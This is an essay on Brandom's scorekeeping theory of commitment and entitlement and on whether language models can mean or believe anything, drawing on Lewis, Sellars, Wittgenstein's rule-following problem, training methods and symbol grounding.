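# Can keeping score of a machine's commitments show that it means or believes anything?

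## Keeping score of what speakers are committed to

In the philosophy of language, scorekeeping is the idea that people in a conversation keep track of what each speaker has claimed, what follows from those claims, and which claims the speaker is entitled to make. The American philosopher Robert Brandom took the idea further in *Making It Explicit* (1994), using it to explain what it is for words to mean something and for a person to believe something. People now talk with computer programs too, and they keep track of a program's answers in much the same way. The question is whether this practice could ever show that a program means or believes anything, or whether it only shows how people have chosen to treat the program.

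Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a cake recipe that is safe for a guest with a nut allergy. The answer begins "This cake contains no nuts", but the ingredients include marzipan. The user replies that marzipan contains almonds, so either the claim or the recipe has to change. The chatbot apologizes and gives a new recipe. The user treated the first sentence as a claim, worked out that it ruled out marzipan, found marzipan in the ingredients and asked for a correction. She would have done the same with a baker. Most people would also say that the baker believed the cake was free of nuts, but it is much less clear whether they can say this of the chatbot.

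### Commitment and entitlement

Brandom (2018) writes that a speaker who makes a claim commits herself, using a kind of authority to make herself responsible. She is committed to whatever the claim binds her to, including what follows from it, whether or not she notices. Reinikainen, in *Brandom and the Pragmatist Quest for Semantic Objectivity*, gives the example of someone who claims that grass is green. A listener who thinks that everything green is coloured will treat her as also committed to "grass is coloured", even if she has never thought about it. The listener also treats her as obliged to uphold her claim if someone questions it, which goes beyond predicting that she would repeat it.

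Entitlement is a speaker's standing to make a claim. A speaker can be committed to a claim without being entitled to it. For example, a man who announces that the train leaves at nine because he dreamt it is committed to that claim but has no standing to make it. Reinikainen describes two ways of gaining entitlement in Brandom's model. A speaker can show that the claim follows from other claims she is already entitled to make, or she can defer to somebody else who made it. Both ways risk an endless regress, since each supporting claim could need support of its own. Brandom stops the regress by treating speakers as entitled to some claims by default. Anyone may in principle challenge these claims, but the challenger needs a reason too.

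Two claims are incompatible when commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. A person can still be committed to both, as people often are, but cannot be entitled to both. On Brandom's account, to understand what someone has said is to know what she has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it. This is the core of inferentialism, the view that the content of a claim lies in what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes. Most of these inferences, such as the step from "green" to "coloured", depend on the content of the words and not on logical form alone. Philosophers call them material inferences, and many of them fail when further facts are added.

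One more distinction matters for everything that follows. A normative status is actually being committed or entitled. A normative attitude is taking or treating someone, oneself included, as committed or entitled. Debt is a familiar parallel: a person can owe ten pounds that everybody has forgotten, and a lender can chase someone who has already paid. Brandom's unusual move is to explain the attitude first, and then to explain the status as whatever the attitude attributes. In the simplest practices, treating someone as committed comes down to a readiness to impose sanctions on her. In more developed ones, what counts is whether the sanction would be in order. (Philosophers disagree about whether attitudes can fix statuses at all.)

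### How the score changes

*Pragmatism and Inferentialism* (MacFarlane 2009) describes a model in which each participant keeps a page for every other participant, with one column for commitments and one for entitlements. A scorekeeper K's page for a speaker S lists a set of commitments, C_K(S), and a set of entitlements, E_K(S). If a claim is in C_K(S) but not in E_K(S), K has grounds to sanction S for it.

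Three relations between claims govern the updating. Let Γ stand for one or more premises.

- An inference from Γ to p is commitment-preserving when anyone who is committed to Γ is thereby committed to p as well. When K finds Γ in C_K(S), K adds p to C_K(S).
- An inference from Γ to p is entitlement-preserving when anyone who is entitled to Γ is thereby entitled to p as well, barring defeaters. When K finds Γ in E_K(S), K adds p to E_K(S), unless C_K(S) holds something incompatible with p.
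- Claims p and q are incompatible if commitment to either rules out entitlement to the other. When K finds p in C_K(S), K keeps q out of E_K(S), and the other way round.

In MacFarlane's example, Jill keeps score on Tom, who asserts that boysenberries are red. Jill thinks that red things are coloured, so she also lists "boysenberries are colored" among Tom's commitments. If he has already said that boysenberries are blue, she treats him as entitled to neither colour claim. If she thinks their being red is a good but defeasible reason to call them edible, treating him as entitled to "red" leads her to treat him as entitled to "edible".

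When S asserts p, K adds p to C_K(S), the commitments K attributes to S, along with everything K thinks p commits S to. By default K also adds p to E_K(S), the commitments K takes S to be entitled to. But if p clashes with a commitment already in C_K(S), S loses her entitlement to both. The assertion also lets other people defer to S about p.

If K accepts a challenge to p as fair, K removes p from E_K(S) but leaves it in C_K(S). S is still committed to p but for the moment is not entitled to assert it. She also loses any entitlement that rested on p alone.

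S can defend p by asserting something that supports it, or by pointing to somebody else who has the standing to assert it. If K takes the support to be good, p returns to E_K(S). The defence is itself an assertion, so it is recorded on the page with its own consequences and can be challenged in turn.

A retraction removes p from C_K(S), together with the commitments that were there only because of p. If p had been blocking S's entitlement to an incompatible claim q, the retraction also removes that obstacle.

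All of this depends on K's view of what follows from what, not S's. MacFarlane points out an odd result. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are two old names for Venus. A scorekeeper who knows this should treat anyone entitled to "Phosphorus is bright" as also entitled to "Hesperus is bright", even a speaker who thinks the names belong to two different bodies and has looked at only one of them. This makes it much harder to tie entitlement to evidence.

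MacFarlane also argues that inferring, the activity that gives inferentialism its name, has no official place in the model. If Tom is challenged for saying that an apple is ripe, he can reply that it is a Winesap and it is red. This defence succeeds if the scorekeeper thinks those facts support his claim. Tom need not have reasoned that way, or even see the connection. The three relations also don't determine what anyone should conclude. A speaker who discovers that her claim commits her to something absurd should probably drop the claim rather than accept the absurdity. So the relations are rules for keeping the record, and the record doesn't include how a speaker arrived at what she said. A machine can therefore pass the test even if it produces its answers in a strange way, so passing is little evidence of how it produced them.

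### Two listeners and a bridge

Scorekeepers who hear the same words can keep different scores because their background beliefs differ. Suppose Ann tells Ben and Cara that Dora may drive over the bridge in her own vehicle. A minute later she says, "The bridge is closed to lorries." Ben believes that the bridge is the only road to the harbour and that Dora drives a van. Cara knows of a second road that lorries may use, and believes that Dora drives a lorry.

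| Claim | Ben's score for Ann | Cara's score for Ann |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is closed to lorries | committed, entitled | committed, not entitled |
| Dora may drive her vehicle over the bridge (said earlier) | committed, entitled | committed, not entitled |
| No lorry may drive to the harbour | committed, entitled | no entry |
| Dora may not drive her vehicle over the bridge | no entry | committed, not entitled |

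Ben has added a consequence about the harbour that Cara has no reason to add. Cara has found a conflict that Ben cannot see. She takes Ann to be committed to both sides of it, so she treats Ann as entitled to neither. Ann may be unaware of all this, and may have no idea what Dora drives.

Now Cara objects, "But Dora drives a lorry." Ann can respond in several ways. She can take back the remark about Dora, and then Cara restores Ann's entitlement to the claim about the bridge. Or she can take back the claim about the bridge, and then the line about the harbour disappears from Ben's page too, though nobody has mentioned the harbour. Or she can answer that Dora sold the lorry last week and bought a van. If Cara believes her, Cara will conclude that the two claims never conflicted, and will have to revise her own beliefs as well as her score for Ann.

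Reinikainen notes that each scorekeeper in effect keeps two lists for each speaker: the commitments the speaker would acknowledge, and the commitments the scorekeeper thinks she has actually undertaken. Cara's two lists for Ann differ over the commitment about Dora that Ann would deny. Ben and Cara could argue over whose list of Ann's commitments is right, each relying on his or her own beliefs about roads and vehicles. Brandom denies that anyone has a privileged position from which to read off the correct list. In his view, all scorekeepers share the distinction between what is correct and what someone merely takes to be correct, but they don't have to agree on where it falls.

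### One scoreboard or many

The word "scorekeeping" had an earlier use in philosophy that is easily confused with this one. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, compared conversation to baseball. At any point in a baseball game, the score, in his extended sense, is a list of seven numbers: the runs for each side, the half of the inning, the inning, and the strikes, balls and outs. The list begins at (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0), and rules determine how play changes it. Lewis proposed that a conversation also has a score, which includes what the parties take for granted, which objects are most prominent, and how strict the standards of precision are.

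Conversational score differs from baseball score in one large respect, which is that it constantly adjusts to make what people say acceptable. A batter who walks to first base after three balls does not change the count to four. But if a speaker says "Italy is boot-shaped" and nobody objects, the standards of precision drop enough to make the remark acceptable, and "France is hexagonal" then passes as well. Lewis called the rules behind such adjustments "rules of accommodation".

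In Lewis's model, a conversation has one score at each stage, which mostly records the background against which people speak. In Brandom's, each participant keeps a score for everyone present, themselves included, recording what that person answers for. Ann, Ben and Cara therefore keep nine scores between them, and n participants keep n². Brandom's model also has nothing like accommodation, so Ann's remark about lorries does not make Cara count Dora's lorry as a van.

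The two models are compatible. Ben and Cara may share Lewis's score, both taking it for granted that there is a bridge and that Ann means the one in town, yet keep different records of what Ann is committed to. A short note called *Scorekeeping* (2018) outlines a combined model on which a speaker who asserts something both proposes to add information to the common ground and undertakes commitments. The note treats these as complementary descriptions of asserting. Brandom's half of the model is the one that bears on machines, because only that half makes a particular speaker answerable.

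Lewis considered two analyses of what makes it true that there are two outs in a baseball game. On one, the rules determine the score from what the players have done, so a scoreboard can be wrong. On the other, the score is by definition whatever the authoritative scoreboard registers, so that scoreboard cannot be wrong, though its operator may deserve blame. Lewis declined to choose between them for baseball. For conversation, he suggested a middle way in which the score is whatever the participants' mental scoreboards register, and a mental scoreboard is whatever state comes closest to changing as the rules require. The question of status and attitude is similar, because someone who thinks the pages in people's notebooks can all be wrong about Ann needs something besides the notebooks to make them wrong.

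### Commitment in place of belief

Brandom uses the concept of commitment in place of belief. For Brandom, the beliefs a speaker expresses when she sincerely asserts something are commitments she undertakes by asserting it. On a more common picture, a belief is an inner state that helps cause what a person says and does, and other people infer it from the outside. On his account, nobody has to look inside Ann's head for something beyond her commitments to find out what she believes about the bridge. Everyday talk of belief can mean either what a person would acknowledge or what her claims commit her to, and this ambiguity causes its own problems.

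This rests on what MacFarlane calls pragmatism about meaning, the view that notions such as content and reference serve only to explain how people properly use language. He compares this to being chic, since it would be absurd to say that someone who passes every public test for being chic is, deep down, not chic. Philosophers who disagree, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, tie meaning to lawlike links between inner states and the world, or to evolutionary history. They can allow that someone might know everything about how a creature uses its words and still have to examine its brain to learn what they mean. If they are right, we may have to study a chatbot's internal workings or history to judge whether it means anything, whereas if the pragmatists are right, everything relevant can be observed in how its words function among the people who deal with it.

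How well commitment can replace belief depends on what a commitment is, and Brandom is less clear about that. He says that commitment and entitlement correspond to obligation and permission. But obligations are obligations to do something, like paying taxes, and MacFarlane cannot find anything that commitment to p is a commitment to do. It can hardly be a commitment to assert p and all its consequences, since there are infinitely many of them. It might be a commitment to show, when challenged, that one is entitled to the commitment to p, but this explanation relies on the very notion it is meant to explain. Laurier, in *How Normative Is Brandom's Inferentialism?*, argues that the analogy with obligation and permission cannot be right, and doubts that commitment is a normative notion at all. He would rebuild the theory on entitlements and on the commitments that speakers acknowledge.

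Brandom's considered answer is that these statuses are just something to keep score with, like balls and strikes. A strike is not itself an obligation, though a batter with three of them has to leave the plate. MacFarlane illustrates this by imagining scorekeepers who play the same game but never use the word "commitment", speaking only of sentences in the red column and sentences in the yellow column. On this reading, it takes little to get an entry in the red column, and it would be strange if that were enough to make something a believer. Any significance commitment has must come from the rules that connect entries to one another and to what people may then do about them.

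### What a language model is

The artificial speakers in question are mostly language models. A language model is an artificial neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains how such a network produces text. The network computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) given all the tokens before it: P(token_i | token_1, …, token_(i−1)). After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. The software adds a likely token to the text, feeds the longer text back in, and repeats. The dominant design, the transformer, has a mechanism called attention that lets the network use relevant earlier words, for example to connect "it" with "class" in "The student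 chose the class because it was easy".

Developers usually train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's weights to improve its predictions of text, often using trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In posttraining, they train it further on example prompts and responses, and then on responses that people have ranked, to make its answers more helpful, honest and harmless.

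Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a language model cannot do anything as sophisticated as reasoning because it only predicts tokens. Anyone who reasons this way ignores posttraining and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full account of what the system does. The description above contains no commitments or entitlements, but neither would a description of Ann's neurons, and on a scorekeeping view we should not look for them in either description.

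### The scorekeeping argument

Put together, these materials yield a short argument, which can go by the name of the scorekeeping argument:

1. To mean or believe that p is to stand committed to p within a web of reasons.
2. A speaker stands committed to p when scorekeepers properly treat it as committed to p.
3. Scorekeepers properly treat some artificial systems as committed to things.
4. So some artificial systems mean and believe things.

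Steps 1 and 2 summarize Brandom's theory, in which the three relations form the web of reasons. Step 3 is a claim about machines that does not follow from the theory alone. The conclusion follows if the three premises are true and their words have the same meaning throughout.

Someone can reject step 1 without rejecting the pragmatist outlook. MacFarlane points out that Donald Davidson agreed that theories of meaning must fit how people use language, but based his own theory on truth rather than inference. Millière and Buckner question whether the statistical patterns a model learns amount to inferential roles or only simulate them without the required normative force. A defender of scorekeeping can offer a partial reply, that this force comes from the practice of holding speakers to what they say and not from inside the speaker. But that reply puts the whole burden of proof on steps 2 and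 3.

Philosophers already use these concepts to argue about machines, but not all for the same conclusion. Arai and Tsugawa (2024) propose Brandom's inferential semantics as a framework for understanding language models. *What Is Distinctive About Human Intelligence* uses commitment and entitlement to defend what sets human beings apart, and Muhammad, in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, tests a real chatbot answer against Brandom's standard for giving reasons. So accepting the vocabulary does not settle whether a machine means or believes anything. Most of the dispute is over the word "properly" in steps 2 and 3.

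Step 2 would fail without that word, because people plead with cars that will not start and argue with satellite navigation, and no one thinks this gives the machines beliefs. So the treatment has to be proper, which could mean several things. It could mean that the treatment is accurate, because the system really is committed. Step 2 would then be true but explain nothing, since it presupposes the status it was meant to explain, and nobody could establish step 3 without first settling whether machines have commitments. It could mean that the treatment is useful. Step 3 would then be easy to establish, since checking a chatbot's answers against one another is obviously sensible, but step 2 would be doubtful, because the usefulness of treating something as committed is a fact about the people who do it. Or it could mean that the treatment is correct by the standards of the practice itself,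 by which Cara can be right or wrong to hold Ann to the remark about Dora. The argument needs this third reading, so its defender has to say what those standards are and then show that they extend to a machine.

The sense must also stay the same between the two steps. The user who found marzipan in the recipe had an excellent reason to hold the chatbot to "no nuts", since her guest could have fallen ill. She would have had just as good a reason if she had read the words on a misprinted packet, and nobody thinks a packet believes what is printed on it.

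## A parrot that says "red" and a language model that draws conclusions

Unlike the words on a packet, which stay the same whatever is inside, a parrot's words can depend on what is in front of it. Suppose a trainer rewards a parrot for saying "red" when someone holds up a red card, until the bird says it reliably for red cards, tomatoes and fire engines and stays quiet at everything else. Somebody in the next room could then learn the colour of the card from the bird. Brandom, following the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989), still denies that the parrot has the concept of red or has claimed anything. If he is right, that supports step 1 of the scorekeeping argument, that to mean something is to be committed to it within a web of reasons, because the parrot's "red" has no place in such a web.

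A person who calls a card red can conclude that it is coloured, and she can't also call it green all over without taking something back. If she finds out that the lamp lighting the card is red, she has a reason to withdraw her claim. The parrot does none of this. If it said "red" and then "green" at the same plain card, it would get no seed for the second word, but it would not have contradicted itself. Sellars described this as the difference between describing and labelling. *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There* (Sambrotta, 2023) quotes him as saying that words describe objects only because they locate them "in a space of implications", and that without this they merely label.

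The parrot has a reliable differential responsive disposition, meaning that it responds dependably to one sort of thing and differently or not at all to others. Thermostats have such dispositions too, and so does iron, which rusts in damp air but not in dry, yet nobody thinks iron has a concept of damp. *A Brandom-ian view of Reinforcement Learning towards strong-AI* (2018) sets out the ranking that Brandom builds on this. At the bottom are simple performers, which only react, as the parrot does when it says "red". Above them are rational beings, who give and ask for reasons, and at the top are logical beings, who also have words such as "if" and "not" to state the inferences they accept. Some critics doubt that anyone could be rational in this sense without logical words.

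Unlike a thermostat, a parrot sees the card and wants the seed. In Brandom's terms, it is sentient but not sapient. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, explains sentience as the conscious awareness of embodied creatures, which shows in how flexibly animals move around to meet their needs. Sapience is conceptual understanding, the ability to grasp contents that inferences connect.

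The trainer could teach the parrot more sounds, so that it adds "coloured" after "red" and says "no" when somebody asks "green?". This looks hopeless, because each new sound is one more trained response, now to a noise instead of a card, and it is hard to see why a thousand of them would add up to understanding if one did not. Yet training a language model on trillions of words is rather like this, and the result looks much less hopeless.

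### Mastering the role of a word

Unlike the parrot, a current language model can draw conclusions from the claim that something is red. If a user tells it that an apple is red and asks what follows, the model answers that the apple is coloured, that it is not green all over, and that it may well be ripe. If the user adds that this variety turns red weeks before it ripens, the model drops the remark about ripeness. The model can also reason with made-up words. If the user says that every blicket is red, that nothing red may go in the tin box, and that this thing is a blicket, the model concludes that it may not go in the tin box.

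Ryan Simonelli argues from such abilities in *Sapience without Sentience* (2026). The abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, adopts an inferentialist account of concepts, on which someone possesses a concept if they have mastered the inferential role of a linguistic expression, such as "red". Simonelli then suggests that training on linguistic data is in principle sufficient for this mastery. If so, a model trained only on text could possess concepts and understand what it says. As the title indicates, it could do this without being conscious, unlike the parrot, which is conscious but lacks the concept of red.

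The claim is only about what is possible in principle, and how well a particular model has mastered a particular word has to be tested. Still, the claim is less odd than it sounds, because text is largely a record of people drawing conclusions, objecting to them and taking things back. People have written millions of sentences that make sense only if red things are coloured, even though they rarely say so.

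Arai and Tsugawa reach a similar view from a different starting point. The usual theory of meaning for language models is distributional semantics, which holds that a word's meaning shows in the words that tend to appear near it. In their conference paper *大規模言語モデルと ISAアプローチ* ("Large language models and the ISA approach"), they argue that Brandom's theory is a better fit. ISA stands for inference, substitution and anaphora, the three parts of Brandom's account of content. Inference covers whole sentences. For example, "this apple is green" is incompatible with "this apple is red". Substitution extends this to single words. If we replace "red" with "scarlet" in many sentences and see which inferences still hold, we learn what "red" contributed to them. Anaphora covers words like "it", which take their content from an earlier expression and so let a speaker keep talking about the same apple.

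Arai and Tsugawa favor Brandom's theory largely because it does not start from the idea that words stand for things, which suits a system trained only on text. That is a good reason to describe models in the theory's terms, but it is weaker evidence that models mean anything. A theory of valid argument also fits the arguments printed in a logic textbook, even though the textbook doesn't understand them.

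Piantadosi and Hill (2022) also defend meaning in language models by appeal to roles, but they define a concept's role by how a system's internal representational states relate to one another. They conclude that researchers have to examine these relations to settle whether a model means anything, and can't settle it from the model's architecture, training data or training objective. On Brandom's account, roles belong to a public practice and concern what a speaker may and must say, so a model could have the internal relations that Piantadosi and Hill require without being committed to anything.

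Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, stays closer to Brandom. He argues that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't stop an AI system from being a rational agent. He also argues that any system able to join in the game of asking for and giving reasons has a place in the "space of reasons", Sellars's phrase for the setting in which people justify what they say. Few inferentialists would reject that condition, but they disagree about what counts as taking part in the game.

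Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, challenges those who deny that models play at all. He separates inferential semantics, a grasp of how sentences bear on one another, from referential semantics, a connection between words and things. He argues that anyone who denies that models have inferential semantics implies that they memorized all their inferences. It is hard to believe that a model memorized its inference about the blicket and the tin box. But a system might neither memorize its inferences nor understand them. It might extend a pattern to new cases without being bound by any rule, and the critics think that language models do this.

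### Fitting a rule and following one

Sambrotta's commentary defends and extends the article *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons*. According to Sambrotta, the article's main criticism is that models conform to the patterns of good inference but do not follow its rules. He takes this diagnosis from Brandom, who drew much of it from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

Wittgenstein's example is a pupil continuing a series of numbers. Suppose the pupil has written 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural thought is that he is following the rule "add two", or f(n) = 2n. But those four numbers also fit the rule

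f(n) = 2n + (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4),

because the added product is zero for each of the first four terms. For the fifth term it is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, so this rule requires 34 where "add two" requires 10. With other formulas we can make the fifth term anything we like. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits infinitely many rules.

This is a problem for the view that Brandom calls regularism, on which rules are just regularities in what people do. If the pupil writes 34, he breaks one regularity but keeps to another, and nothing in his behaviour shows which of them was his rule, so a regularist has no basis for calling this a mistake. Brandom calls this problem gerrymandering, after the practice of redrawing electoral districts to get the desired result. The same problem arises with the parrot. If it says "red" at the sight of an orange one evening, its record so far fits two explanations: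 it may have made a mistake, or it may have been responding all along to things that are red or, at dusk, orange.

Writing the rule down doesn't solve the problem, because people can apply a written rule correctly or incorrectly too. The pupil might take "add two" to mean "add two up to 1000, and four after that". This is a difficulty for regulism, the view that to follow a rule is to consult an explicit statement of it. On this view, the pupil would need a second rule to interpret the first correctly, a third to interpret the second, and so on without end. Sambrotta applied this regress to computers in 2023. Symbolic AI, the older style of artificial intelligence, tried to write down all the practical know-how behind intelligent behaviour as programmable rules. Sambrotta argues that a device cannot get meaning from an internal representation in this way, because the representation would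 need interpreting too.

Brandom avoids the problem by starting with practice. People already treat one another's performances as right or wrong before anyone states a rule, and explicit rules only put into words what was implicit in that treatment. Language models contain no written list of inference rules, so they avoid regulism, but Sambrotta places them on the regularist side. He argues that they conform systematically to inferential patterns without any grasp of what makes an inference correct.

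The gerrymandering argument applies to people as well as models. Ann has used the word "red" a finite number of times, and her record fits just as many strange rules as a model's does. So the argument refutes a theory of what rule-following is, but it doesn't distinguish those who follow rules from those who only seem to. To conclude that models don't follow rules, Sambrotta needs the further premise that Ann takes part in the right sort of practice and a model does not.

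Sambrotta's earlier article weakens one way of supporting that premise. In it, he agrees with Wittgenstein that following a rule doesn't depend on what goes on inside anybody, and he concludes that computers would have to follow the rules of language independently of their internal states and mechanisms. If so, having a statistical mechanism can't disqualify a model, yet much of the 2026 commentary relies on models being statistical. His case is stronger if it relies instead on the difference between how people bring children into the practice and how developers train models.

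### Correcting a child and correcting a model

A small child points at an orange and says "red". Her father says, "No, that's orange." On Sambrotta's account, he is both marking her remark as wrong and treating her as having made a commitment she must answer for, so she can be challenged and has to adjust what she says. Sambrotta holds that such correction helps the child learn the rules of language and is also part of what makes those rules what they are.

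Pretraining looks very different. Each time the network predicts a token, the software computes a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −ln P(the token that actually came next).

Suppose the text reads "ripe tomatoes are red". The loss is about 0.22 if the network gave "red" a probability of 0.8, and about 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. An algorithm adjusts the weights a little to reduce the loss, and the process repeats on an enormous scale.

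This is more than regularism, because pretraining measures the network against a standard other than its own habits, and the network can fall short. But the standard is an odd one for a speaker, because it rewards the network for matching the text whether or not the text is true or anyone had reason to write it. When a character in a novel lies, the lie is the correct prediction. Sambrotta allows that models may master norms for which words follow which, but insists that the norms of inference are "of a wholly different kind". A defender can answer that good prediction involves good inference, since nobody predicts the last page of a detective story well without working out who did it. That seems right about what a model can do, but it doesn't address the complaint that the model conforms to inferential norms without answering to them.

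Human feedback looks more like the child's case. In a common version of the method, a rater reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Suppose both are recipes for a guest with a nut allergy, and one of them contains marzipan. The rater picks the other. From many thousands of such choices, developers train a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, so that

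P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that a rater will prefer A about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

Norms do plausibly enter here, since the rater rejected the marzipan for a reason and her judgement changed what the model will say. Arai and Tsugawa also look to human feedback for the normative side of language models, and use it to support an account of truth as consensus. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that a system's outputs are meaningful, whether or not anyone interprets them, if its internal states were selected to respond to particular conditions in the world and those states help to cause the outputs. Raters who reward accurate answers could be selecting states in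 this way.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* explicitly leaves open whether models understand anything or perform linguistic acts. If its account is correct, words can have meaning because of a history of selection, without anyone being committed to anything. That would support machine meaning, but it would also be a counterexample to step 1 of the scorekeeping argument.

The rater is unlike a teacher because her reasons never reach the model. The model is trained only on her preferences, mixed with those of other raters, and some of these preferences reflect a liking for long answers or flattery. She can also rank one answer above another without holding the model to anything. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them as commitments. The child will in time own the norms for using "red". She will ask why something isn't red, argue back, and correct her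 younger brother. The rater's choices may make a model very responsive to norms without giving it any way to own them.

The bareness of the signal can't be the whole difference, because parents often correct children without giving reasons, and children pick up most of their words by listening, with no correction at all. Continuity seems to matter more. When the user in the kitchen pointed out that marzipan contains almonds, the chatbot took account of it for the rest of the conversation, but its weights would normally have stayed the same. When a child learns the same fact, her family will still hold her to it next week.

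*Reflecting on Language and Cognition in Large Language Models* cites research from 2023 indicating that models learn most of their capabilities in pretraining. If so, a model can already draw conclusions before it gets any human feedback. That would be a problem for anyone who hopes that human feedback turns pattern-matching into inference, or who thinks that a learner can master inferential roles only by being corrected.

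The 2023 evidence is old for this field, and later training relies far more on the stages after pretraining. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems where a program checks the answer, so the reward depends on whether the answer is right, not on what a rater likes or what some text said. Sambrotta's claim that the norms in a model's training remain those of word co-occurrence does not describe this training well. His list of methods that bring in correction also includes Q-LoRA, which is only a way of adjusting a model with less memory and implies nothing about what the adjustment rewards. Still, a checking program does not hold anyone answerable, so better rewards do not by themselves bring a model closer to the child's position.

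In 2023 Sambrotta gave another reason why nobody can hold today's machines responsible: they cannot suffer or enjoy anything, so they cannot appreciate punishment as punishment or reward as reward. If he is right, sapience requires sentience and Simonelli is wrong. But feeling rewards is not enough for sapience, since the parrot enjoys its seed and is no closer to having a concept. It may not be necessary either, because in the scorekeeping model the basic penalty for a bad claim is the loss of entitlement, and Ann can lose that without noticing. By 2026 Sambrotta had shifted the emphasis, arguing that models lack "not merely sentience" but the capacity to occupy normative statuses at all.

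### Whether "only statistics" proves too much

Describing a model as having only learned statistics doesn't show that it understands nothing. Many people who doubt that models understand anything would rely on that description, and would find all this needlessly complicated. Their argument comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, and it would rule out understanding in people too. Babies learn which syllables tend to follow which well before they can talk, and a patient enough scientist could describe Ann's whole education in terms of neurons, without using the word "reason".

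In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine this style of argument, the attempt to explain away the apparent minds of language models by giving a different causal account of their behaviour. They find that such accounts can weaken the case for attributing mental states to models but are not decisive.

Once we learn that the parrot was trained with seed, we no longer need to suppose that it thinks the card is red. The training explains both why it says "red" and why it has nothing more to say. Saying that the language model learned the statistics of text explains much less about its answer about the blicket and the tin box. It explains why the answer is in ordinary English, but not why it is correct, unless those statistics include the structure of the argument. If they do, it is misleading to say that the model learned only statistics.

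Sambrotta would grant that Ann has neurons. He would reply that other people brought her into a practice in which her claims commit her, whereas developers calibrated the model to reproduce regularities, and he regards this as a difference in kind. That is a fair reply, but it makes the statistics irrelevant, because his argument then depends on the claim that models are not participants in the practice.

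*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) makes a version of the claim that depends less on what goes on inside a model. People who read a model's outputs keep score by attributing a commitment, assessing whether it is warranted, and carrying on from there. The paper argues that the model triggers this in readers without keeping score itself, and that scorekeeping requires the parties to assess one another. This version is better because we can at least investigate whether a model tracks what has been said and objects when somebody goes back on it.

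Sambrotta rules out that kind of evidence. He grants that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and retract claims, but he calls the results "degenerate speech acts", which imitate assertion without its commitments. He argues that behaviour alone can never establish sapience. If Wittgenstein was right, what happens inside the machine cannot establish it either. That leaves the standing that others give a speaker, and Sambrotta needs to explain why they could not give it to a model. Without that explanation, his objection to step 1 becomes a dispute about steps 2 and 3.

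### Does the concept of red require seeing red?

Unlike a text-only model, the parrot can look at a card. Sellars distinguished moves within language, such as the step from "red" to "coloured", from transitions into it (seeing a card and saying "red") and out of it (saying "I'll stop" and braking). If the concept of red requires both moves within language and transitions into it, then neither the parrot, which can't make the moves, nor the text-only model, which lacks the transitions, has the concept.

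Many inferentialists think meaning requires both inferences between sentences and links to perception or action. Simonelli disagrees in earlier work. He distinguishes strong inferentialism, which also admits rules that connect perceptual states with sentences or sentences with actions, from hyper-inferentialism, which admits only rules that connect sentences with other sentences. He thinks the strong theory is circular. It contains a rule such as "when you have a visual experience of red, you may say 'this is red'". But to specify which experience this is, the theorist has to call it an experience of something's being red, and so relies on the meaning that the rule was supposed to explain.

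His replacement is an inference that a scorekeeper makes about somebody else. From "the ball is in front of Ann", "the ball is red" and "the lighting is good", Ben may infer "Ann sees that the ball is red". The inference holds only by default, since Ann may have her eyes shut. Together, such inferences capture how seeing relates to red, and neither Ben nor a language model needs eyes to make them.

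People who are blind from birth give this some support. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* uses "strong embodiment" for the view that understanding "that car is red" means simulating the experience of seeing red. If so, somebody who has never seen red must lack some basic understanding of the sentence. John Locke thought much the same. Trott counts the visual knowledge of congenitally blind people as one of the problems for this view. A blind woman can know that ripe tomatoes are red, that nothing is red and green all over, and that a red light means stop, and it would be strange to tell her that she doesn't know what she is talking about. However, she has her other senses and lives among sighted people she can ask. Her case shows only that a speaker can do without one sense, which doesn't establish that a speaker can do without all of them.

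This worry is a case of the symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised in 1990. If a system explains each symbol only by means of other symbols, how does any of them come to be about something in the world? Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would face the same problem. Reto Gubelmann argues in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need* (2024) that the problem arises only if we think of meaning as a link between inner symbols and outer things. He holds that words in a natural language have meaning because there are norms for using them, and that those norms are enough. Luciano Floridi and colleagues (2025) object that models avoid the grounding problem rather than solve it, because they work on text that people have already connected with the world.

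The objection has some force even for an inferentialist. The norms for "red" include settling disagreements by looking, which a text-only model can't do. But most human knowledge also depends on other people's observations. Scorekeeping allows for this, because a speaker can become entitled to a claim by deferring to someone who is already entitled to it. A model that states the colour of a distant star is deferring to astronomers, as is nearly everyone else who knows it.

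*The Ontic-Epistemic Distinction* suggests that symbols acquire meaning only for an agent with something at stake, such as its own survival, in how it responds to its surroundings, and that perception is not the central issue. Current language models appear to have no such stake. The parrot has one because it can go hungry, but it still has no concept of red, so stakes may contribute to meaning but cannot replace inference.

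Many current models accept images as well as text, and developers have connected some to robots. Such a model can say "red" when shown a red card, as the parrot does, and then draw conclusions that the parrot could not. If perception was all that text-only models lacked, engineers can supply it. But Sambrotta's objection would still apply, because a camera does not make a system answerable for what it says.

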